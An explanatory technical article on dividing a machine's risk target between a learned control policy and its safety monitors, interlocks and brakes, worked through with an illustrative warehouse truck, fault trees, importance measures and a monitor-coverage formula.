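# Dividing a system's risk target between a learned controller and its safety backups

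## Risk targets, learned controllers and backups

A risk target is the highest tolerable rate of a defined harmful event for a whole machine. Engineers divide the target among the machine's parts by giving each part a budget, which is the rate of harm it may contribute. This works well for parts that wear out, because manufacturers can count their failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that civil aviation has so far given numerical budgets only to hardware, and relies on a rigorous development process to keep errors out of software.

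A learned controller, or policy, chooses a machine's actions and is trained from data or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). No software development process removes all its errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training gives little weight to rare events. Designers therefore add backup devices to catch the policy's mistakes. With these backups, the policy can be allowed to fail more often than the whole machine.

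### The truck and its target

For example, a driverless warehouse truck might have a learned policy that controls its steering and speed. A separate monitor with its own laser scanner can cut drive power and apply the brakes, whatever the policy commands. The harmful event is hitting a person fast enough to injure them, and the risk target, T, is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, or one such collision in ten million hours. All the truck's figures are illustrative.

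One truck running day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each working 5,000 hours a year, would take two years. If that fleet only just met T, it would injure someone about once every two years.

How the harmful event is defined matters as much as the number. A bump at creeping speed does not count against this T, and neither does a falling load, which needs its own target. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes a narrower definition from the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks. That clause requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, but does not cover a person who steps into its path. The T used here counts everyone struck, so driving fast past a blind aisle end can be an unsafe command even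 when the aisle looks empty.

### Rates per hour and probabilities on demand

The policy drives continuously, so it is measured by a rate, λ, the number of commands it issues per hour that would cause the harmful event if nothing stopped them. The monitor needs to act only when such a command arrives, so it is measured by its probability of failure on demand, q, which has no units. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives collision avoidance as an example of a continuous function and a manual safety shutdown as an example of an on-demand one.

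In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) write the rate of harm for a single protective device as the rate of demands times the probability of failure on demand. Their example is a gas plant's flare system, in which an automatic valve must open when pressure climbs too high. If pressure reaches the trip point twice a year, the valve function must fail on no more than 5 demands in 1,000. If pressure reaches that point twenty times a year, the limit is 5 in 10,000.

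Part of q comes from unnoticed failures. Suppose a device fails silently at a rate of r per hour and technicians test it every τ hours. A fault goes undetected for half the test interval on average, so the probability that the device has failed at a random moment is about rτ/2. The flare system's components have a combined silent failure rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so testing them every 2,439 hours gives the required 5 × 10⁻³.

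The product of the demand rate and q stops being a good estimate of the rate of harm once demands come much more often than tests. A failed device then meets its next demand almost at once, so the rate of harm from silent failures levels off at r. For this reason, safety standards rate a continuously working device by its failures per hour. The process-industry standard that Lundteigen and colleagues discuss prescribes the probability of failure on demand when demands come less than once a year, and permits either measure when they come more often. For a truck working 5,000 hours a year, the threshold is λ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The limit at r, however, applies only to harm from failed devices. A working monitor that fails to recognise certain dangers runs that risk at every demand, so the resulting harm keeps rising with the demand rate.

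### Random failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some degradation mechanism (cited in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). For example, a manufacturer can't predict when a particular bearing in the truck's scanner will seize, but it can state the failure rate if it has tracked thousands of bearings.

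The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the body that publishes IEC 61508, defines such a failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can eliminate it. Suppose the truck's training data contained nobody crouching beside a pallet, and the policy drives on whenever it meets such a person. Installing a new computer with the same policy would not fix the failure.

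A trained policy's errors are of this systematic kind. Pai points out that a model which no longer learns in use is a fixed function, so the same input always brings the same response, right or wrong. The element of chance lies in which inputs arrive. Pai accordingly defines the failure probability of such a model as the summed probability of the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · e(x)

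Here p(x) is the probability that situation x arises, and e(x) is 1 if the response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a policy picks its actions partly at random, e(x) is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the sum is calculated the same way.

λ depends on the workplace as well as the policy. Suppose the truck passes ten aisle ends an hour, someone is crouching in its path at 2 of every 100,000 of them, and the policy fails in exactly those cases. The policy's failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ per aisle end, and λ is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. In a warehouse where staff pick goods from floor level and crouch in the truck's path ten times as often, the same policy has a λ of 2 × 10⁻³ per hour.

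The risk target must also cover situations outside the setting the system was designed for. Kläs and colleagues describe a stop-sign recogniser for German roads that may miss at most 0.002 of signs without giving a warning. If 0.0005 of its inputs come from elsewhere, for instance because the car has crossed into France, they count all of those as misses, which leaves an allowance of about 0.0015 for German roads.

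People have long disagreed about whether such numbers belong in a safety calculation. A note in IEC 61508, reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, states that engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not those of systematic failures, because the events leading to them are hard to foresee. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says that measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible, and extends the objection to machine learning. It adds that trying to do so does not help uncover the design problems behind systematic failures.

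Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, had answered the older form of this objection on a mailing list for safety engineers. Littlewood wrote that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur, but its failures are still a random process because nobody knows when it will next receive an input that makes it fail. Jensen (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replied from experience with military systems that failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for ordinary probability to describe.

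Littlewood's argument shows that a failure probability can exist, but knowing its value is harder. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that past records predict future failures only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past inputs, not merely a similar one. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its critical function. Its operating records contain no examples of that mode. A new user whose equipment occasionally happens to send the input combination that switches the mode on will see failures of a kind absent from the records.

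Statistics are far more reliable in a warehouse than on a battlefield, and the National Academies report also describes the surroundings of warehouse machines as reasonably predictable. For the truck, λ is usable as long as the layout, stock and working habits stay as they were when it was measured. The complaint about design problems still applies, though. An engineer can't tell from a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁴ that people crouching beside pallets are the cause, so someone has to look for causes as well as count failures.

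### Kinds of backup

The truck's monitor is a monitor with shutdown, which checks the policy's commands or their effects and removes power when they breach a limit. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls such a device a trip and advises that it should not reset itself without good justification. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that has a trip. A separate, fast obstacle detector groups laser-scanner points into objects and checks whether any of them will meet the forklift's path, given its speed and braking. If one will, the forklift brakes to a standstill and stays there until an operator gives it a new input.

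Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, observe that this arrangement protects against erroneous function, meaning a wrong output, and assumes that loss of function, meaning no output, matters less. That assumption suits the truck, because a truck that stands still for no reason costs money but injures nobody.

An interlock works earlier, by physically preventing an action unless a safety condition holds. For example, a switch on a loading-bay gate can keep the truck's drive motor disconnected while the gate is open. The switch needs no information about the policy, and the truck stays in its safe state throughout. HSE notes that interlocks are inherently self-resetting, so the truck can move again when the gate closes. However, an interlock covers only dangers that a simple condition can capture, which excludes a person crouching behind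 a pallet.

A monitor can hand control to a simpler controller instead of shutting the machine down. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) builds on an older design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller runs freely inside a set of states from which a simpler, well-verified controller could still take over, and the monitor switches controllers at the edge of that set. This depends on finding the edge at design time, because the fallback cannot save the machine if the switch comes too late. Fenn and colleagues discuss the same idea in aviation, where it is called runtime assurance, and require more rigorous assurance for the monitor, the switch and the fallback than for the complex function. They are more doubtful about designs in which the complex function must detect its own failure and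 give up control, since learned components have a limited ability to do that.

Designers can also run several channels in parallel. A channel is a component, or chain of components, that can keep the system safe by itself. On the truck, one channel might be a learned detector that uses cameras and another a geometric calculation that uses laser distances, with the truck allowed to move only while both report a clear path. Two copies of one policy would protect against a computer failure, but both would keep driving towards the crouching person. Channels with different designs can also fail in the same situation. Törngren and colleagues also raise the problem of what to do when two active channels disagree, which in this example the truck would handle by stopping.

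Human operators also serve as backups. HSE's guidance typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It allows a failure rate as low as one in a hundred only where designers have taken exceptional care over alarms and training.

### When stopping is not safe

Some machines are dangerous when they stop. Törngren and colleagues give the example of an automated car that halts in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. The car has to reach a minimal risk condition, perhaps by driving to the side of the road, so it needs sensors, a planner, steering and power that still work after the main controller has failed. For process plants, HSE similarly distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which depends heavily on utilities that can fail.

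For a fallback that must keep operating, q therefore has to include the chance that it fails on the way as well as the chance that it fails to start. If it breaks down at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thirty-second manoeuvre to the roadside adds less than 10⁻⁶ to q, while a two-hour flight to a runway would add 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The consequences of false alarms also differ. A needless stop in a warehouse is a nuisance, but a needless emergency manoeuvre on a motorway puts people in danger because of the monitor itself. Törngren and colleagues warn that a simpler and more defensive supervisor may cause new hazards in this way. Its designers therefore cannot simply make it more sensitive until it misses nothing.

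The truck is close to the easy case, because stopping from warehouse speeds on a level floor leaves it very nearly safe. Hard braking could still shift a raised load, and the truck might stop across a fire exit.

### How often may the policy be wrong?

If the truck had no monitor, every unsafe command would end in a collision, and λ could not exceed T even if nothing else on the truck ever failed. That would allow the policy one unsafe command in ten million hours. With the monitor, an unsafe command causes a collision only if the monitor fails to stop it, so λ can be larger than T. How much larger depends on how often the monitor fails, how many of its failures occur in the same situations as the policy's, and how much of this anyone can demonstrate before the truck enters service.

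## Dividing the target with a fault tree

Before engineers can set a limit on λ, they must decide how much of T the policy may use up. Their usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, recount that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave a very low chance of success. This result led NASA to avoid numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

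### Building the truck's tree

A fault tree starts from one harmful event, called the top event. For the truck, this is hitting a person fast enough to injure them. Below the top event, the analyst writes the events that could cause it and joins them with gates. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. The analyst keeps splitting events until reaching basic events, which either have failure data or need no further explanation.

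The truck's top event is the output of an OR gate with three inputs: a failure of the drive or brakes, an unsafe command from the policy that nothing stops, and a cause of collision that the analyst has not modelled. The second input is the output of an AND gate, because it requires both an unsafe command and a failure to stop the truck. The failure to stop is the output of another OR gate, because either the monitor does not intervene or it intervenes and the brakes do not work.

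The third input is there because no fault tree is complete. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. Analysts find the minimal cut sets with Boolean algebra, in which a plus sign means OR and a dot means AND. If C is an unsafe command, M is a monitor that does not intervene and K is a brake failure, the unsafe-command branch is:

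C · (M + K) = C · M + C · K

The branch therefore has two minimal cut sets, each with two events. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise looking first for cut sets with only one event, because a single failure is enough to cause harm. A cut set of identical parts is also suspicious, since one manufacturing defect could disable all of them.

### Putting numbers on the gates

For an OR gate with inputs A and B, the probability of the output is:

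P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

When both probabilities are small, analysts leave out the last term and add the other two. The sum is never too low, and it is accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1. The truck's failures are so rare that the overlap makes no practical difference.

For an AND gate, the probability is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

This becomes P(A) × P(B) only if the two events are independent, meaning that A does not change the probability of B. If B happens whenever A does, the result is P(A), and the second safeguard adds no protection. For example, a monitor might fail to react to one person in 4,000 overall but to half of the people the policy misses. The correct multiplier for P(A) would then be 1/2, and using 1/4,000 would make the truck look 2,000 times safer than it is. The figures below assume independence, which is a strong assumption for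 two devices that watch the same aisle.

Each of the truck's cut sets contains exactly one event with a rate per hour, and any other events have probabilities of failure on demand. Multiplying the rate by these probabilities gives the rate of the cut set, and the rate of the top event is approximately the sum of the rates of all the minimal cut sets.

Suppose that once every 100 hours someone steps out so close to the truck that only its brakes can prevent an injury, and that the brakes fail in one in a million of these cases. The policy issues 2 × 10⁻⁴ unsafe commands per hour, and the monitor fails to intervene with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Some drive faults, such as a broken steering link, could also cause a collision whatever the policy and monitor do.

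| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fault that nothing can counter | single event | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Person steps out, brakes fail | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Unsafe command, brakes fail | 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unsafe command, monitor does not intervene | 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first three rows add up to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is the truck's budget for drive and brake failure. The fourth row uses the whole 5 × 10⁻⁸ budget for unsafe commands that are not stopped. Collisions in which the monitor intervenes but the brakes fail count only against the drive-and-brake budget. The remaining 3 × 10⁻⁸ of T is a reserve for causes outside the tree.

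### One set of brakes, one event

The brakes are easy to model incorrectly in the fault tree because the policy and the monitor share them. An analyst might reason that the truck has two ways to stop for someone who steps out, since either the policy or the monitor can see the person and brake. On this reasoning, each way fails if its decision-maker or its brakes fail, and the truck hits the person only if both ways fail.

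If the analyst draws a separate brake failure for each way of stopping, the tree contains two events with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each. Multiplying them gives 10⁻¹², as though the truck had a second set of brakes in reserve. With a single event K in both places, the algebra is different:

(C + K) · (M + K) = C · M + K

K combined with itself is still K, and K alone is enough to cause the collision, so any other combination that includes K is redundant. This makes the brakes a single point of failure. At one such encounter per 100 hours, brake failures cause 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, while the tree that treats them as two independent events would give 10⁻¹⁴. Fault-tree software can make this simplification automatically, but only if the analyst uses the same name for the event in both places.

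Any other part that the policy and monitor share, such as a battery or a wheel-speed sensor, needs the same treatment. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a computer system in which one network failure cuts off several processors. The analyst can draw the network failure as an input to each processor's failure, or use a special gate that makes all the processors fail when the network does. Causes that disable two physically separate parts are harder to draw, and analysts often estimate them with a beta factor instead.

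### Running the tree backwards

To allocate a target, engineers reverse the calculation described so far and work down from the top event to the basic events. At an OR gate, the sum of the input budgets must not exceed the output budget, and at an AND gate, their product must not exceed it.

Many divisions pass this test. The truck would also meet T with 10⁻⁸ for drive and brakes, 6 × 10⁻⁸ for unsafe commands and the same reserve. Within the unsafe-command branch, a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with a monitor that fails once in 4,000 demands gives the same result as a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with a monitor that fails once in 100. The tree can rule out divisions that exceed the target, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the others.

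In larger systems, engineers often allocate the target by trial and error. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes a protective function whose failure can lead to consequences of several severities, each with its own tolerable frequency. The calculation starts with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, which makes the two worst outcomes, "catastrophic" and "major", too frequent. Lowering it to 0.004 over a few rounds brings every category below its limit. Because the strictest category sets the required probability, a protective function may have to be much more reliable than most categories require.

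### Equal shares

The simplest rule is to give every part the same budget. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate and monitor AI risk continually, divides an allowed failure probability evenly over three components and every future time step. The paper describes this rule as easy to use when there is no principled reason to favour one component, but not necessarily efficient.

There is also a mathematical argument for equal shares. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers a chain of steps in which step k fails with probability at most αₖ, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chain then succeeds with probability at least the product of the terms (1 − αₖ). If the sum of the αₖ is fixed, this lower bound is highest when they are all equal. The paper adds that if some steps are much harder than others, giving the harder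 steps larger shares may work better in practice.

This advantage shrinks as the budget gets smaller. With a total of 0.1 over two steps, equal shares guarantee a probability of 0.9025, while shares of 0.01 and 0.09 guarantee 0.9009. With a total of 10⁻⁷, the difference between any two divisions is less than 10⁻¹⁴, so there is no real mathematical reason to divide a target as strict as the truck's equally.

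An equal division would also work poorly for the truck. Each of the two modelled branches would get 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than the brakes and drive need, but λ would have to fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ if the monitor stayed the same.

### Shares based on reliability or cost

Engineers can instead base the budgets on what each part can achieve, by reducing every part's estimated risk by the same proportion. If the first estimates for the truck were 4 × 10⁻⁸ for drive and brakes and 10⁻⁷ for unsafe commands, halving both would produce the truck's actual division. However, this method gives riskier parts larger budgets, so an early, pessimistic estimate for the policy could permanently leave it with too large a budget.

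The division can also take cost into account, because the same improvement may be cheap for one branch and expensive for another. Suppose that halving a branch's failure rate always doubles its cost, so that branch i with budget Bᵢ costs cᵢ/Bᵢ, where cᵢ is a constant. For a fixed total budget, the total cost is lowest when moving a little budget from one branch to another saves nothing. This happens when cᵢ/Bᵢ² is the same for every branch, which makes each budget proportional to the square root of cᵢ.

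The truck's budgets for its two modelled branches are in the ratio 2 to 5. Under this cost rule, that division is the cheapest if c is 6.25 times as large for unsafe commands as for drive and brakes. An equal division would then cost about 18% more. In practice, the policy's cost curve is hard to find. A brake supplier can quote a price for a more reliable brake, but another year of training might halve the number of rare mistakes the policy makes or might achieve nothing, so nobody can quote a dependable price for that improvement.

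### Shares guided by importance

Importance measures show how much each basic event matters to the top event. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a basic event is the share of the top event's probability, or rate, that comes from minimal cut sets containing that basic event. The Birnbaum importance is the difference between the top event's probability when the basic event is certain and when it is impossible. It measures how sensitive the top event's probability is to a change in the basic event's probability, whatever the basic event's current probability.

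On the truck, the monitor ranks above the brakes on the Fussell-Vesely measure, because cut sets containing a monitor failure account for 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the 7 × 10⁻⁸ modelled collisions per hour, or 71%, while those containing a brake failure account for about 15%. The Birnbaum measure reverses the ranking and is 51 times as high for the brakes as for the monitor. If the brakes were certain to fail, every close encounter and every unsafe command would end in a collision, at a rate of 1.02 × 10⁻² per hour. If the monitor were certain to fail, the added rate would be only 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

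Halving the monitor's failure probability would prevent 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, about five times as many as halving the brakes' failure probability, so money for improvements should go to the monitor or the policy first. The brakes should get the most careful maintenance, because a small absolute rise in their failure probability would increase the collision rate more than the same rise for any other component.

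According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability in many past analyses. They also report that some industries used importance measures to cut resources, such as those for testing and maintenance, by as much as 40% without making the top event more likely. Savings like these depend on the tree being right. If the analyst had drawn two separate brake events, the brakes would have looked unimportant on both measures.

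### The reserve

The truck's reserve of 3 × 10⁻⁸ is a judgement, because no calculation can give the rate of causes that nobody has thought of. A reserve of 30% leaves room for causes discovered later without making the other budgets impossible to meet, but engineers could also defend 20% or 50%.

Engineers have good reason to keep part of the target in reserve, because a fault tree can omit causes of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard calculated top-event probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower as fictitious, because the analyst has generally missed more likely causes. They recommend comparing the tree with records of actual failures and asking why any are missing from it. If the truck's engineers learn that spilled oil has lengthened stopping distances in other warehouses, they can add it as a basic event and allocate part of the reserve to it. If the reserve runs out, they have to reduce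 another budget or change the design.

Checking a fault tree's assumptions can also reveal missing causes. In a fault tree for an emergency-braking system with a learned sign detector, Pai assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive uncorrupted and that the scene contains nothing the detector could mistake for the relevant sign. These assumptions keep the example simple, but each leaves out a way for the system to fail.

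### From the tree to a learned component

Pai's tree treats insufficient performance by the sign detector as a basic event with its own probability budget. This event does not include failures of the computer that runs the detector.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed carrying a learned component's error upwards through the safety analysis. They would use a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how often a trained classifier errs on new inputs, to check that the rate of a hazard stays tolerable. They acknowledged that the bounds then available for deep networks differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude, which would make them loose enough to use up almost any risk budget.

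Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead work down from the system's risk target in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks. The vehicle has to recognise these objects with a learned detector and keep a safe distance from them.

The method begins with a list of properties that the vehicle must have, including the safe distance. A hazard and operability study then examines the flow of data between components with guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". For example, a misclassification can cause the object detector to pass a wrong value to the path planner, which can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The study also suggests countermeasures, such as acoustic guidance,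 or keeping the maximum safe distance when the detector is uncertain.

A cause can have several consequences and a consequence can have several causes, so engineers can't convert the results of such a study directly into a tree. Dong and colleagues first write out chains of events, such as one that runs from the misclassification of an object, through the route-planning software, to the loss of the safe distance. The last event in the chain becomes the top event of a fault tree, the first becomes a basic event, and gates connect the chains that lead to the same result. Engineers then set a tolerable probability for the top event and try different ways of dividing it until they find a practical one. The classifier's share is a limit on its probability of misclassification per random input, counting only mistakes that affect safety. If the classifier can't meet the limit, the engineers retrain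 it or improve other parts of the vehicle.

Dong and colleagues show the structure of the underwater vehicle's tree but give no probabilities for it. They suggest human performance as a benchmark for the overall target, but they lacked data on human divers. The case does include the detector's average precision in tests, which was 0.99 for gas tanks and 0.84 for oil barrels. Average precision combines false alarms and missed objects over a range of detection thresholds, so engineers cannot use it as a failure probability in a tree.

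The detector's budget would also have to be divided further, because the detector has to classify an object correctly, locate it, do both in time and then track it. Dong and colleagues develop the argument only for classification, which could have only part of the detector's budget in a full analysis.

In the stop-sign example in Kläs and colleagues, the recogniser's developers must demonstrate with 99.99% confidence that it meets its component target of missing at most 0.002 of stop signs. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, fewer than 149 misses would be acceptable, although 0.002 of the images is 200. The recogniser therefore has to perform noticeably better than its target for the test to demonstrate compliance.

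Kläs and colleagues assume that a conventional analysis such as a fault tree has already supplied the 0.002. This figure is much larger than a typical risk target, and it makes sense only when combined with other events under the same AND gate. A car that meets one stop sign an hour would miss one without warning roughly once every 500 hours. Most of these misses would not end in a collision, because the junction might be empty or the car might have a map that shows the sign. The analyst has to give the other events under the gate probabilities too, and check that these probabilities do not rise in the situations where the recogniser fails. Heavy rain, for example, might hide the sign and also make it harder for other drivers to stop.

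### Order, duration and changing conditions

An ordinary fault tree is static. It records which events have to occur, but not in what order, for how long or under what conditions.

Stamatelatos and colleagues show why the order of failures matters, using a machine that has a main unit, a spare and a switch between them. If the switch breaks after the spare has taken over, the machine keeps running. If the switch breaks before the main unit does, the machine stops when the main unit fails. For constant failure rates λₛ for the switch and λₚ for the main unit, the probability that the switch fails first is λₛ/(λₛ + λₚ). Similarly, the failure of the truck's monitor matters only if it comes before the unsafe command.

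A special gate can represent the order of events, and the analyst can solve the resulting tree as a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so analysts use Markov models only for the parts of a tree where order matters and ordinary gates for the rest.

Duration matters because a hazard may last only seconds. A person crossing the aisle is in danger only while the truck could still hit them, and a monitor that reacts a second late may be no better than one that never reacts.

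A static calculation can account for changing conditions by weighting each failure mode's probability by how often its conditions occur. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) does this for a car's emergency-braking vision system, dividing a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour among the system's failure modes. Noise from an ageing sensor is present in every hour, so it has a weight of 1.

Weighting allows a high failure rate in rare conditions. Suppose the truck spends 2% of its hours in a cold store where its cameras fog up, and engineers assign 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the unsafe-command budget to those hours. The collision rate in the cold store could then reach 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times T, while the truck still met its target overall. Someone who worked there all day would face a risk far above the target in each hour of driving, so engineers may need a separate limit for each area.

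### A road model with eight states

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the static tree with a model that follows an automated car through changing conditions. The model has eight states, because the car is either at an intersection or between intersections, travelling fast or slowly, and braking for a hazard or not. Speeds above 15 metres per second count as fast, and only accidents at those speeds count as serious. The rates at which the car moves between states come from recordings of human drivers. In a braking state, an accident can follow if perception misses the hazard, or if perception detects it but the driving policy responds wrongly.

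The first set of experiments assumes that the car responds perfectly to every hazard it detects immediately. If perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, or just over a year of continuous driving, is 0.001 for a serious accident and 0.0012 for a minor one. The second set assumes perfect perception and a policy that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ while the car is responding to a hazard. At the higher rate, the probabilities rise to 0.012 for a serious accident and slightly over 0.02 for a minor one. At the lower rate, the total stays well below 1%.

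Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy. They describe the difference from the perception experiments as two orders of magnitude, but in their figures it is a factor of about 12 for serious accidents and 17 for minor ones. They also compare a probability per hazard with a rate over time, so the result holds for the values they chose and does not show that policies generally matter more than perception.

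Some of the difference follows from the assumptions. In the perception experiments, the car always notices an overlooked hazard after a short delay, and no accident can happen before it does. An overlooked pedestrian would be in much more danger if the car never noticed them. The traffic model is also rough. The recordings contain 2 moves from one of the eight states to a second state and 2,599 to a third, yet the model gives the rarer move nearly twice the rate of the other. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they initially ignore these differences in frequency.

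The finding is more convincing as a guide to where improvements help. When both perception and the policy could fail, raising the policy's failure rate after late detection by as much as a hundredfold made almost no difference, because late detections were rare. The result depended mostly on the failure rate after timely detection. In another set of experiments, reducing the policy's failure rates tenfold cut the probability of a serious accident only threefold, from 0.018 to 0.006, because other causes then made up more of the risk. The same would happen on the truck if its engineers kept improving the policy but not the brakes.

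The policy rate in this model includes any safety monitor, so the policy and monitor share a budget of 10⁻⁶. Popov and colleagues consider such a rate very challenging to demonstrate for something as complex as a driving policy, which is one reason to add a monitor.

They see the model as a way to divide failure budgets early in a design, before the car has driven enough to measure its accident rate directly. The model also allows different limits in different states. Overlooking a hazard raised the risk of a serious accident more in fast driving between intersections than at intersections, so they would improve perception for fast driving first. A model of the truck could similarly separate blind aisle ends from open floor and fast travel from slow, with the strictest limit on unsafe commands applying where the truck passes blind aisle ends fast.

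## How much a monitor lets the policy's share grow

In the fault tree, the truck's monitor had a single probability of failing to intervene, 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which combines two kinds of failure. With probability q, the monitor is out of order when the policy issues an unsafe command. A working monitor may also fail to recognise the command as unsafe in time. The monitor's coverage, k, is the fraction of unsafe commands that it recognises in time when it is working.

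### The credit formula

The monitor stops an unsafe command only if it is working, with probability 1 − q, and recognises the command in time, with probability k. It therefore stops a fraction k(1 − q) of the policy's unsafe commands, and the rest get through:

rate of unstopped unsafe commands = λ[1 − k(1 − q)]

This rate must not exceed the budget B, so the largest permissible λ is:

λ = B / [1 − k(1 − q)]

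The truck's budget for unstopped unsafe commands is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose its monitor has a coverage of 0.99 and a q of 10⁻³. A fraction of 0.01099 of unsafe commands then gets through, so λ can be as high as about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one unsafe command in 220,000 hours. Without a monitor, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the monitor lets the policy's share grow by a factor of 91.

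At this limit, the fleet of 1,000 trucks would issue about 23 unsafe commands a year, and an unsafe command would cause a collision once every four years.

The fault tree used a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 44 times too high for this monitor. A monitor that fails to intervene only once in 4,000 demands needs a coverage of at least 0.99975, even if it never breaks down. If the engineers can only achieve 0.99, they have to improve the policy instead. The formula also assumes that the monitor's breakdowns are independent of the policy's mistakes. If the two have common causes, the formula needs a correction, and the engineers may have to improve the policy further.

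### Coverage sets a ceiling

The fraction that gets through has two parts:

1 − k(1 − q) = (1 − k) + kq

The first part is commands that even a working monitor misses, and the second is commands it would have caught if it had not been broken. On the truck, the two parts are 0.01 and about 0.001, so the first uses 91% of the budget. A monitor that never broke down would still let 1% through, which limits the growth in λ to a factor of 1/(1 − k), or 100.

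The table gives the factor by which a monitor raises the permissible λ.

| Coverage k | q = 10⁻² | q = 10⁻³ | Never breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 909 | 10,000 |

Making the truck's monitor break down a tenth as often would raise the permissible λ by only 9%. Halving the fraction of unsafe commands it misses would raise λ by 83%, to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. Reducing breakdowns helps more than improving coverage only when coverage is already very high, as in the bottom row, where q is 10⁻³ and breakdowns account for 91% of the unsafe commands that get through.

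### Silent failures and test intervals

The truck's q comes from the rτ/2 rule for silent failures. If the monitor's silent failure rate r is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the test interval τ is 1,000 hours, or about ten weeks of use, q is 10⁻³.

This rule is an approximation. Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, in *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis*, use the full expression:

q = 1 − (1 − e^(−rτ)) / (rτ)

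For the truck, the approximation and the full expression both give 0.100% (10⁻³) when rounded to three decimal places. They differ noticeably only if a device is likely to fail between tests. When rτ is 1, the approximation gives 0.5 and the full expression gives 0.37.

Jahanian and colleagues analyse the shutdown system of a gas-fired boiler. Each sensor develops undetected faults at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and technicians look for them every two years. Faults that the electronics report are five times as common, but technicians repair them within eight hours. The probability that a sensor is out of order is therefore 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ from undetected faults but only 2 × 10⁻⁶ from reported ones. To keep faults from going undetected for long, the truck's scanner might check every second that a fixed mark on the chassis appears at the right distance. A fault found this way stops the truck at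 once and adds almost nothing to q.

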